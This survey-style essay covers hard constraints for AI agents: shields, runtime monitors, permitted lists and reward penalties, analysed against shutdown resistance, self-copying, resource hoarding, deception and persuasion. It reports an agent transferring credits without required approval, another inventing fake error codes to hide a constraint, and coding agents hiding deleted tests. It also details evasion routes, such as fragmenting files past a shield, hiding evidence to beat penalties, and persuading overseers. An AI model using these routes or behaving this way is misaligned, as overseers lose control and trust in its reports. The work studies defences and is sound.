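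In the comments on the Arbital article, a reader called Paul agrees that it is hopeless to maximise a goal and rule out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, so he doubts that reasonable people will build advanced AI this way. The reply is that advanced agents will probably maximise something over a rich range of options, even if they are "approval agents", which choose the actions they expect an overseer to approve. Both sides agree that ad hoc penalties would not stop a strong optimiser from finding bad solutions, but they disagree about whether important AI systems will be strong optimisers.

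Arbital concludes that it would be better to confine an AI to approved categories of strategy than to let it consider any strategy not on a banned list. A shield built this way would refuse any action it doesn't recognise. This should work well for a robot that can only lift, carry and put down parcels, but less well for an office assistant, because "send an email" might be an approved action and yet lead to almost anything. Arbital's companion article, *Averting instrumental pressures*, describes the hope of finding a general method that would prevent the pressure towards strategies such as resisting shutdown or making external copies from arising at all.

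### Learning the rule behind the patches

Another proposal treats patches as examples from which the agent learns a general rule. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner adds a patch forbidding it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and later a red one, and gets a new patch each time. The robot could infer from these patches that it shouldn't break any vase, instead of treating them as three separate rules. A child scolded for breaking a white vase easily infers that breaking a blue one is wrong too.

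This may work when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples, as "break no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But the simplest rule can be the wrong one. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may explain its rewards more simply than the goal they had in mind. It is also unclear how far the agent would generalise. It might never learn from patches about household accidents that it shouldn't lock up small children, and it might learn to manipulate the people who supply the patches.

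Stronger search makes the problem harder, because the agent considers strategies less like the examples. If the inferred rule is part of the agent's policy, nothing outside the agent enforces it. Designers could build the rule into a shield instead, but the agent might find cases that the shield misclassifies.

### Agents that settle for less

An agent built to stop at "good enough", to avoid the loopholes that maximising reward may lead to, can still tend to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that satisficing agents, which pick at random among the options whose expected value reaches a threshold, share this tendency with maximisers in the situations their theorem covers.

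They illustrate this with a Pac-Man game that has three outcomes: dying immediately, eating a cherry or eating an apple. The outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3. In two of the six possible orders, death is worth 0 and the agent always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both reach the threshold, so the agent is equally likely to die or survive. Death is never more likely than survival. Like the earlier theorem, this is a comparison across many possible goals.

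How a particular satisficer responds to bans depends heavily on its threshold. In the off-switch example, a satisficer with a threshold of 6 never chooses plain work while any of the evasive strategies is available. With a threshold of 5, it chooses plain work a quarter of the time, and successive bans raise this to a third, then half, then all of the time. With a threshold of 8.5, only disabling the switch is good enough. If the designers forbid that, no option reaches the threshold, and the definition of a satisficer does not determine what the agent does.

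Turner and Tadepalli's result also covers an agent that draws k options at random, with replacement, and takes the best. The number k is a simple measure of how hard the agent searches. Plain work is the worst option in the example, so the agent chooses it only if every draw is plain work. With n options, this has probability (1/n)ᵏ.

| Forbidden | Plain work, k = 1 | Plain work, k = 3 | Plain work, k = 10 |
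|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| Disabling | 33% | 3.7% | 0.002% |
| Disabling and copying | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An incomplete list of bans noticeably improves the behaviour of the weakest searcher but hardly affects the strongest. A complete list works for all of them.

Real agents also have to discover their options before they can compare them. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, couldn't learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere had no effect on where it went. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores much better, to be far easier to redirect. In 2022 they argued that the only reason agents of the time were not dangerous was that they could not learn the complicated sequences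 of actions needed to resist shutdown.

Recent language-model agents can plan much longer sequences, though not reliably. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) replaced tools that agents needed with misleading alternatives. To succeed, an agent had to detect the problem, discard the corrupted results and find another way to complete the task. Performance dropped especially sharply when the replacement tools failed silently. A ban can therefore appear to work only because the agent is bad at replanning, and a better model might get around it.

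An agent may find another route and still not take it. In a scenario from *Instrumental Choices* (2026), an agent is 500 credits short and needs the finance department's approval to transfer credits between teams. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recorded that someone had to act, left the credits alone and explained that a transfer would be outside the official workflow. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, transferred 500 credits from another team and recorded the problem as mitigated. *Instrumental Choices* warns that these two selected runs don't establish how common either behaviour is. GPT-5.5 evidently knew about the transfer, so it didn't hold back because it had failed to find that option. The approval rule wasn't a hard constraint either, because the agents could make the transfer without approval.

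### The case for absolute prohibitions

A prohibition with loopholes may still be worth having. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems to treat certain acts as forbidden, however much value they would produce. Most of the proposal concerns how the agent makes decisions, rather than a mechanism outside it.

His main argument is that some acts are almost certainly mistakes. Suppose that, before observing an AI, we think there is a one-in-a-million chance that people would want it to kill millions, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is misaligned on this question. If it then turns out to want to kill millions, misalignment is about a thousand times more likely than a correct judgement, so forbidding the act would almost never prevent something good. The argument concerns only the value of blocking one act, so it holds however hard the agent searches and even if it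 has substitutes.

Barrington also considers an AI that wants to replace humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Its designers could try to make it believe that humans are more valuable, but it might draw dangerous conclusions from this false belief, or discard it after finding contrary evidence. A prohibition only stops the AI from acting on its estimate of value, and leaves the estimate unchanged. Barrington sees this as an advantage, but in the Arbital story the unchanged estimate produces the next loophole.

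Barrington accepts that loopholes are a problem. A ban on killing might lead an AI to make people so miserable that they kill themselves. For shutdown, he wants the AI to have a duty not to interfere with the button and another to comply when someone presses it, though it may still prefer that nobody does. This avoids the delicate task of making the AI exactly indifferent to the button, but he expects the AI to look for loopholes in its duties, so designers have to specify the duties precisely. Arbital considers such precision infeasible in a rich domain.

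Risk creates another difficulty, since a ban on any chance of killing would rule out driving to the supermarket. Barrington's agent calculates each act's expected violation of its duties, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number n, and compares acts by their ordinary value only when the rounded figures are equal. If disabling the switch counts as a violation of 1 and n is 0.1, a plan with a 4% chance of disabling it has an expected violation of 0.04, which rounds to zero. The agent may then choose that plan for its other benefits. An agent that searches hard could look for plans whose expected violation is just small enough to round to zero, or divide a forbidden act into many small risks. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. The probabilistic shields of Heck and colleagues similarly keep track of risk already taken.

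Some researchers expect advanced agents to abandon such rules because maximising expected value would serve them better. Barrington replies that this depends on what training rewards. Suppose a drug cures headaches but kills half the patients who take it. A trainer could punish the agent for prescribing it even when the patient recovers, so that breaking the prohibition would not bring more reward. In another design, one module maximises reward but can act only through a "vetoer", which refuses acts that carry too much risk. This is close to a shield, except that the vetoer learns what to refuse. The maximising module learns which proposals the vetoer will refuse and stops valuing them, but it also learns where the vetoer's limits are. If it searches well enough, it may find harmful proposals that the vetoer accepts.

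*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a related condition. When an agent ought to shut down, blocking the shutdown should always be a dominated choice, meaning it is never the best available. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, as Barrington's prohibitions do.

### Brittle or crippling?

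Critics have argued that a capable agent can usually get around a narrow constraint, while a broad one usually keeps the agent from doing its job. For example, a rule that allows only reversible actions would, taken literally, forbid sending an email. If the designers relax it to allow ordinary work, they may also allow a harmful plan made of ordinary-looking steps. One alternative is to give the agent only a rough sense of how reversible its actions should be and have it check with a human when it might be going too far.

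Overly broad rules are easy to find. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that an AI forbidden to cause any harm could act at all, because every action influences many later events, some of which will probably be harmful. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a delivery robot that can save a drowning person only if it risks pushing someone else off a bridge. Its proposal would let higher-priority moral reasons override certain safety constraints, which would then no longer be hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the technical solutions proposed for the shutdown problem have a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse.

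Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "hard constraints" for a few rules that its models should never break, such as a ban on giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. The model is meant to follow these rules itself, whereas a shield would enforce them from outside. Anthropic thinks fixed rules are predictable and testable but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, so it otherwise relies more on the model's judgement.

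As an agent gets better at search, a narrow rule becomes more brittle because the agent finds more of its gaps, but a broad rule may become less crippling because the agent can find more legitimate ways of doing the job. How much a rule can acceptably limit the agent also depends on the harm it prevents. D'Alessandro argues for putting safety first where there is a serious risk of catastrophe, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but cannot reverse human extinction. He also warns that an AI that follows a standard duty-based moral theory need not be especially safe. This suggests choosing prohibitions for the harm they prevent, even if they don't add up to a complete morality.

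Designers also have to consider what the agent will do when no useful action remains. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) reports an experiment that gradually removed the permitted actions of an agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, until it could not meet the user's request. The agent invented audit restrictions, error codes and technical faults instead of revealing the real constraint. In the off-switch example, the third ban leads to a good result only because the agent can still do plain work.

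## Which dangerous strategies can be written as a rule about actions?

A shield can enforce a rule only if it can detect violations in time to block them. For example, it can recognise and block a command that disables an off switch. The rule "never manipulate the overseer" cannot be enforced as directly, because the same message may be honest advice or manipulation, depending on why the agent sends it and what the overseer would have decided without it.

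### What a monitor can detect

Computer security researchers studied this limit long before language-model agents existed. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and most operating-system protections do. Such a mechanism has information about the program's past steps and its next one, but not about later steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

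Schneider proves that a monitor that works by halting a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows after a finite number of steps, like the safety specifications described earlier. The monitor has to check each run on its own. It also can't excuse a violation on the grounds that later steps might make up for it, because the program might stop before taking them. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents, halting a run at the first tool call (an instruction to other software, such as an email program) that breaks a policy.

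A rule that something good must eventually happen, such as the earlier requirement that a robot deliver its parcel, is called a liveness property. A deadline can turn it into a safety property. For example, "the agent eventually stops after a shutdown request" becomes "the agent does no work more than ten seconds after a shutdown request". Deadlines are harder to enforce when the agent has to do something. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe, and a shield can only observe the passing of time. If a rule requires the agent to repair a broken switch within an hour, the shield can't stop the hour from ending, so it can't enforce the rule unless it can carry out the repair itself.

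Other requirements concern several runs at once. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls these requirements hyperproperties and describes a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the requirement that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A system that always outputs the secret bit breaks this requirement, although each of its runs could also have come from the unpredictable system. A monitor that inspects only one of these runs cannot tell which system produced it.

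Designers can sometimes enforce a stricter safety property instead. A program that sends nothing after reading a file can't leak the file's contents in a message, but a monitor that enforces this rule will also block many harmless messages. Schneider points to the extreme case of a policy that forbids every run.

### Gates for agents that use tools

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to language-model agents that send emails, edit files and move money, often irreversibly. Its running example is an assistant with three rules. The assistant must not email personal information to anyone not on an approved list, transfer more than a fixed amount per day to any one recipient, or send anything after the user revokes its access.

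Ray's "gate" is in effect a shield. It decides on each proposed action using the actions executed so far and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contains personal information. A gate is sound if no sequence of proposals can lead to a violation, and transparent if it never alters a sequence that obeys the rule. Ray proves that, if the answers are always correct, a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which sequences of actions have not yet broken the rule.

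Under a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, a transparent gate has to allow any payment the agent proposes, because the confirmation may still come. If it never comes, the agent has broken the rule and the gate can't reverse the payment. A mechanism that held each payment until its confirmation arrived would avoid the problem, but Ray's gates have to decide at once.

The theorem also assumes that blocking an action is harmless. Ray's rules cover only the effects of the agent's own actions, so blocking an action cannot break them. This assumption fails for the physical systems described earlier. A water tank can run dry while the agent does nothing, so the shields for those systems had to calculate a winning region first.

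When a classifier answers the questions and sometimes gets them wrong, Ray's guarantees become statistical. The information available to the classifier limits how good the trade-off can be between missed violations and harmless actions blocked by mistake, and combining classifiers that use the same information cannot overcome that limit. Designers can calibrate the gate on known violations to cap the probability of an unsafe run, provided that later violations are statistically like those in the calibration set. But the calibrated gate may block everything, and the cap may not hold if an attacker can alter the text that the classifier reads.

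Ray also proves that records of runs without a gate are not always enough to predict how well the gate will work. Two agents may behave identically until the gate blocks an action, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation.

Even a correct rule can be hard to analyse in advance. Ray shows that no program can determine, for every set of rules, whether the rules could ever block anything, if they may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. The check is possible if the counters only go up and some further restrictions hold, and such rules still cover spending caps and revoked access. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly shows that no procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, roughly the disposition to accept correction. An efficient randomised check does exist for a limited number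 of steps. A shield doesn't need to decide this, because it checks each action as it comes without predicting the agent's behaviour.

### Shutdown, copies and resources

The convergent strategies differ in how much of them shows in individual actions.

| Strategy | What a shield must observe | Does one step reveal it? | Can permitted steps add up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working after a shutdown request | The request and every later action | Yes | No, if every action passes the shield |
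| Preventing a shutdown request | Access to the switch and to the people who use it | Only for direct tampering | Yes |
| Self-copying | Where the agent's files, and data derived from them, go | Only if it copies them whole | Yes, in fragments |
| Acquiring resources | Running totals across accounts and agents | Rarely | Yes, unless the shield counts them |
| Deception | The truth, the listener's beliefs and the agent's reasons | Usually not | Yes, even true statements can mislead |
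| Persuasion | What the listener would otherwise have decided | Usually not | Yes |

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes shutting down when requested from not trying to prevent shutdown requests. A shield can enforce compliance by blocking every action after the request, as Ray's gate blocks emails after the user revokes access. This is enough for a software assistant, but a moving vehicle also has to come to a safe stop.

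Preventing a request is harder to recognise. Cutting the switch's cable is a single visible action, but an agent could also schedule maintenance for whenever the overseer is on duty, and each calendar entry would look ordinary. Whether the agent is "trying" to prevent a request also depends on its reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if another action would serve it just as well, provided that action were guaranteed to bring the outcome about. In the paper's example, a robot resists shutdown in order to fetch coffee, but would not resist if it were guaranteed to stay on.

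Suppose one robot unplugs its off switch to stay on, and another does so because it needs the socket to charge its battery. If both were guaranteed to stay on, only the robot that needs the socket would still pull the plug. A shield that observes only the action can't tell the robots apart, but it doesn't need to, because a ban on unplugging the switch stops both. The charging robot loses the use of one socket, which is a minor loss.

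Such a simple ban works less well against self-copying. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count a system as shut down only if any subagents it has created have shut down too. A shield can recognise a command that uploads all of a model's files to another machine, but the agent could instead split the files into hundreds of pieces, attach each to a different message and have a program elsewhere reassemble them. Schneider's rule against sending after reading would stop this, but it would also block almost all the agent's ordinary correspondence.

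A finer rule tracks where data came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system whose rules can follow a chain of events across any number of steps and between agents, so a rule could still treat each piece as part of the model. However, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such rules depend on records that an attacker may be able to write to. Complete mediation matters here too, and *guardscope* (2026) presents a framework that predicts which of 15 possible paths a given control can check, then measures the control's coverage.

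Resource acquisition usually happens through repetition. If an agent may spend at most 100 on any purchase of computing time, it can still spend 1,000 in twenty purchases of 50. A running total for each supplier prevents this, in the same way as Ray's cap on transfers, but the agent can then spend 100 with each of ten suppliers. An overall total prevents that too. But with a daily limit of 100, the agent can still spend 36,500 in a year, and several agents working together can each use their own allowance.

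Designers can solve these bookkeeping problems if they know what to count. Money and computing time have units, but useful contacts, passwords and knowledge of a company's systems are harder to add up. A cap also doesn't distinguish purchases for the job from purchases that increase the agent's power, so designers have to set it close to what the job requires.

### Persuasion and the stop rule

The invariant from the off-switch example, "pressing the switch stops all work", does not rule out persuasion, and writing it in temporal logic makes the reason plain:

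G(pressed → no work)

The invariant requires that, at every step, no work is going on if someone has pressed the switch. Suppose the agent persuades the overseer not to press it, then completes the job. "Pressed" is false at every step, so the condition after G is always true and the run satisfies the invariant. The overseer's chance of stopping the agent still falls from 0.5 to 0, although the switch works throughout.

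Carey and Everitt formalise this difference. They call an agent obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means the system has shut down, and "do" means the request is imposed from outside, whatever the human would have chosen. The persuasive agent is obedient, since it would stop if the overseer pressed the switch. But control also requires the human to be vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation than stopping. Threats, lies and withheld information can undermine this vigilance.

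Even when the human is vigilant, an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that turning it off would do serious harm. Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition called caution, which requires that shutting the agent down never leave the human below a neutral level of expected utility. They prove that an obedient, cautious agent that keeps the human vigilant has non-negative expected utility for the human. They admit that some manipulation remains possible. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

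These conditions refer to the human's information and values, which no command or file transfer contains. Designers might instead require that overseers press the switch as often as they would have without the agent's messages. This requirement applies to many runs taken together, like Clarkson and Schneider's example of an average response time, so it can't be broken by a single run in which the overseer doesn't press the switch.

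A ban on all messages to the overseer could be enforced instead. But the overseer would then lose information that helps them decide when to press the switch, which could also help the agent avoid shutdown. Reports in a fixed format, such as the number of parcels delivered and errors made, would preserve some of that information and give the agent much less room to argue. The agent could still influence the overseer through its work, for example by delivering the overseer's own parcels first.

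### A shield against deception

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) built a shield against deception in two small games. They say that one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. They define belief by behaviour, so an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false.

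In the war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and a target doesn't know which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one.

Without any safeguard, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets a reward of 2 by defending, but if it honestly retreated, it would be attacked and get 1. The target still benefits from trusting the signal, because the signal is right nine times out of ten.

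When a weak signaller defends, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it acts as if it had observed strength and would have attacked if it had observed weakness. The signaller defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural definition it doesn't believe that it is strong. If the target were certain not to attack, the signaller would switch to the honest policy and retreat when weak, for a reward of 3. It therefore defended to prevent the attack, and all the conditions for deception are met. Honesty would lower its average reward only from 2.9 to 2.8.

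In the betting game, the signaller sees a random number, 0, 1 or 2, and reports a number to the target, which then bets on which number the signaller saw. The signaller normally gains when the bet is correct. In one round out of ten, it gains more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. Its most profitable policy is to lie in those rounds and tell the truth in the rest.

Sahbane and colleagues compared their shield with path-specific objectives, which cut the causal link from the signaller's decision to the target's during training. In the war game, this leaves the signaller with only the reward for its preferred action, so it learns to be honest. But the method removes honest influence as well as deception, so the signaller learns nothing in the betting game, where all its reward comes through the target's bet.

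The shield starts from a reference policy that is known to be safe. When training finds a better policy, the shield tests it for deception in every possible situation and adopts it as the new reference only if it passes. The shield screens whole policies during training rather than individual actions while the agent runs. With the shield, the agent learned the best honest policy in both games, while with path-specific objectives it did so only in the war game. Without a safeguard, it learned the deceptive policy.

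This success depends heavily on a complete causal model of each game. The shield has to calculate what the target would have done if it had known the truth, and what the signaller would have chosen if the target's decision had been fixed. It can check every case because the war game has two possible situations and the betting game has six, each game lasts one step, and the target's policy never changes. Sahbane and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and warn that the check may be intractable in larger problems. Nobody has a model of how a human overseer would have responded to every message they might have received. A wrong model could also lead the shield to approve a deceptive policy.

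In the betting game, a much simpler shield would work just as well if it had access to the random number. It could block any report that differs from the number, without calculating beliefs or intentions. This works only because the signaller has no way to mislead the target except by reporting a false number. A coding agent could mislead with a true report, for example by saying that all tests had passed without mentioning that it had deleted the ones that failed.

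### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

Designers who can't describe a dangerous strategy may still be able to describe the work they want. A rule that permits only listed actions is a safety property, because the first unlisted action breaks it. In the off-switch example, a shield that permits only the steps of plain work blocks disabling, copying and persuading, even if nobody has thought of them. Leaving an action off the permitted list by mistake blocks a useful action rather than leaving a dangerous one available, as an omission from a forbidden list might.

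TurnTrout's *Worrying about the Vase* (2018) makes this argument for a list of permitted effects. The agent tracks what each object around it is and loses reward when it changes one in a way the list doesn't include, such as from a vase to shards. This is a penalty, not a hard constraint, but the reasoning about omissions applies to both. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds with reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with the list finished every level without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

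A permitted list also has gaps, because it is limited by the terms in which it describes the world. TurnTrout notes that passing a strong magnet over a hard drive would bring no penalty, since the drive is still a drive. An agent might also make a change so slowly that the system treated it as noise. Or it might come to regard a tiled floor as separate tiles, so that taking the floor apart no longer counted as a change. Permitted steps can also add up, so a list that allows changes from A to B and from B to C allows A to C.

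TurnTrout's agent also has a problem he calls clinginess. It loses reward for unlisted changes even when people cause them, so it has a reason to stop people from making those changes, or to lock objects away. A hard constraint on the agent's own actions doesn't create this incentive.

The main drawback of a permitted list is that it makes the agent less useful. TurnTrout suggests that the agent could propose additions, but it would have to be indifferent to whether people approve them, because otherwise it would have a reason to manipulate those people. Writing the list in more specific terms reduces the loss of usefulness. Schneider invokes the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its task requires, and points out that an operating system's general vocabulary is often too coarse for this. For example, permission to "use the network" allows a customer-service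 agent to do far more than it needs to, while permission to "reply to the customer who opened this ticket" is roughly right.

Designers can also combine the two approaches. Schneider shows that several monitors working together enforce all their rules, provided that halting the program is acceptable. One monitor could permit only reading customer files and sending emails, and another could forbid emails to outside addresses once the agent has read a file.

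## Can a penalty in the reward do the same work?

A penalty can work as well as a ban for an agent that maximises expected reward, because the agent never takes an action worth less than its best alternative. The size of the penalty needed depends on how much the agent would gain from the action and how often the overseers notice it.

### The price of disabling the switch

In the off-switch example, disabling the switch is worth 9 and plain work is worth 5. Suppose the overseers detect a disabled switch with probability p and then subtract M from the agent's reward. Disabling is now worth 9 − pM, so plain work is better if

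9 − pM < 5, which means pM > 4.

If detection is certain, any penalty M above 4 is enough. If the overseers notice only one case in a hundred, M has to exceed 400, which is forty times the reward for the job. For a job with a reward of 20, disabling is worth 19 and plain work 10, so M has to exceed 900 at the same detection rate.

If only disabling carries a penalty, the agent switches to copying, which is worth 8, as soon as pM exceeds 1. To make plain work the best choice, the designers also need an expected penalty above 3 for copying and above 2 for persuasion. Persuasion is so hard to recognise that its detection rate could be close to zero, in which case the penalty would have to be enormous.

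The agent may also be able to influence p. With a penalty of 500 and a detection rate of 1%, disabling the switch is worth 9 − 5 = 4. If the agent can hide the evidence, and doing so reduces its reward by 1 but cuts the detection rate to 0.1%, disabling the switch is worth 9 − 1 − 0.5 = 7.5 and is the best choice again. Raising the penalty makes hiding the evidence more valuable.

False alarms limit the size of the penalty too. If the overseers accuse the agent in 1% of honest runs, a penalty of 500 reduces the value of plain work from 5 to 0. With a false-alarm rate of q, the condition becomes (p − q)M > 4. No penalty can meet it if the overseers accuse honest agents as often as guilty ones.

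### A shield that sometimes fails

Imperfect shields have a matching weakness. Suppose a shield blocks 99% of attempts to disable the switch, a blocked attempt costs the agent nothing, and the agent then does plain work. Trying to disable the switch is worth

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 9 = 5.04,

which is still above 5, so the agent tries every time. If the shield lets through a fraction f of attempts, trying is worth 5 + 4f, so even the smallest leak makes it worthwhile. If the agent can also repeat the attempt for free, it has an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts.

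The two safeguards fail in different ways, as the following figures show. They leave out copying and persuasion and allow one attempt per run.

| Safeguard | Worth of trying to disable | Does the agent try? | How often it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | Yes | Always |
| Penalty of 300, 1% detection | 6 | Yes | Always |
| Penalty of 500, 1% detection | 4 | No | Never |
| Shield that blocks 99% | 5.04 | Yes | 1 run in 100 |
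| Same shield, penalty of 0.05 per blocked attempt | 4.99 | No | Never |

A penalty that is slightly too small prevents no violations, while a leaky shield still prevents 99 out of 100. When the two are combined, a penalty of just over 0.04 per blocked attempt is enough, compared with 400 without a shield, because the shield detects almost every attempt and leaves little to gain from trying.

### Can a finite penalty ever be enough?

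Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a system for enforcing rules on language-model agents while they run, and argues that finite penalties cannot replace hard constraints in general. His counterexample has a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one. The risky action gains G with probability 1 − ε and violates a hard constraint with probability ε. If a violation costs M, the risky action has an expected reward of

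(1 − ε)G − εM,

which is positive whenever ε < G/(G + M). With G = 10 and M = 990, the agent takes the risk if the probability of a violation is below 1%. Raising M to 9,990 lowers this threshold to 0.1%, but no finite M lowers it to zero. Besanson adds that very large penalties cause numerical problems in the reward signal.

The argument depends on choosing a small enough ε after M is fixed. If the designers know ε, they can deter the agent with any M above G(1 − ε)/ε. The counterexample is therefore most relevant when one penalty has to cover situations the designers have not seen.

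The penalty applies only if a violation occurs, not whenever the agent risks one. A penalty greater than G for taking the risky action would deter the agent whatever the value of ε. But to impose it, the designers would have to recognise the risky action in advance, in which case a shield could block it.

Besanson claims only that finite penalties fail in some cases. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues study a setting in which such penalties can succeed. The designers know a finite Markov decision process completely and can change the reward for any action in any state. As long as an admissible policy exists, some finite change to the rewards makes every nearly optimal policy admissible.

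Finding the smallest such change is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for all cases. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating it well is NP-hard. The number of admissible policies can grow exponentially, and any of them might be the one that designers can steer the agent towards with the smallest change. The problem becomes easy if actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designers can then treat each state separately. They could also avoid the search by attaching a huge penalty to every inadmissible action, if they are willing to distort the rewards that much.

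In a simulated purchasing task, Besanson's system allowed no hard-constraint violations when its checks were exact. When he added errors to the checks and their enforcement, violations rose with the error rate rather than with the number of opportunities to break a rule. This fits the leaky-shield calculation, but he designed the synthetic task to test the mechanism under controlled conditions.

### Limits on expected cost

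Another approach, the constrained Markov decision process, records unwanted events as costs, separately from the reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as maximising J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J is expected reward and J_C is expected cost under the policy π.

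Besanson sets d to zero, which rules out his risky action however large G is. But a zero limit would also forbid an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation. Many people would prefer a penalty in that case, since it could allow the action.

With a positive limit, the agent can incur cost up to that limit. Suppose disabling the switch has a cost of 1 and the agent does it with probability q. Its expected reward is 5 + 4q and its expected cost is q. If the limit d is 0.01, the best permitted policy disables the switch in 1% of runs and has an expected reward of 5.04, the same as trying to get past the leaky shield. Poor detection undermines this limit as well. If the overseers notice only 1% of disabled switches, an agent that always disables the switch has a measured cost of 0.01 and appears to comply.

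Many algorithms turn the constraint back into a penalty and adjust its size during training. They look for a solution to

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. It tends to rise while the agent exceeds the cost limit and fall while the agent stays below it. In the off-switch example, the agent always disables the switch if λ is below 4 and never does if λ is above 4, so an algorithm that keeps adjusting λ around 4 can swing between two opposite policies. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying optimisation problem as unstable.

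The shape of a fixed penalty also matters. If the designers subtract ρ(q − d)² from the expected reward when q exceeds d, the agent's best choice is q = d + 2/ρ. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 100, it disables the switch in 3% of runs. A larger ρ reduces the excess but never removes it, because the penalty is almost zero just above the limit. A penalty of ρ(q − d) removes the excess once ρ is above 4, because it grows at the full rate ρ as soon as q passes d.

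*CSPO* (2026) gives the general version of this result. Smooth penalties typically enforce a constraint exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity, but some penalties with a kink can do so at a finite coefficient under further conditions. Large coefficients also make training noisier and can lead to overly cautious behaviour. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) similarly notes that a controller may still leave a permitted region if the penalty for leaving is finite.

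Zhang and colleagues keep safety out of the agent's reward. A learned filter, similar to a post-posed shield, corrects each proposed action, and the agent trains on the task reward with the filter in place. With a perfect filter, this leads to the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The filter they use is a neural network with no such guarantee. They train it to minimise both its changes to the agent's actions and a penalty for predicted harm, so the trade-off moves from the agent to the filter. In a simulated walking task, a humanoid robot reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter.

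### Blocking and penalising in Atari games

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows what each action is worth. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) compared blocking and penalties for agents that had to learn this by playing three Atari games. They defined one kind of event in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. A player could avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

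For the first 4.5 hours of training, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the human's decisions. They set its threshold to favour blocking too much over missing a catastrophe. The Blocker took over from the human for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. It was in effect a shield learned from examples, so it lacked the guarantees of a shield computed from a specification and a model.

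A comparison agent also started under human supervision, but afterwards it only received penalties for catastrophes, and nobody blocked its actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode, so it could never gain more from a catastrophe than it lost. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced all rewards to +1 or −1, which made such a large penalty impossible.

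Agents without any safeguard caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The penalty-only agent caused far fewer than the unprotected one, but its catastrophe rate didn't appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

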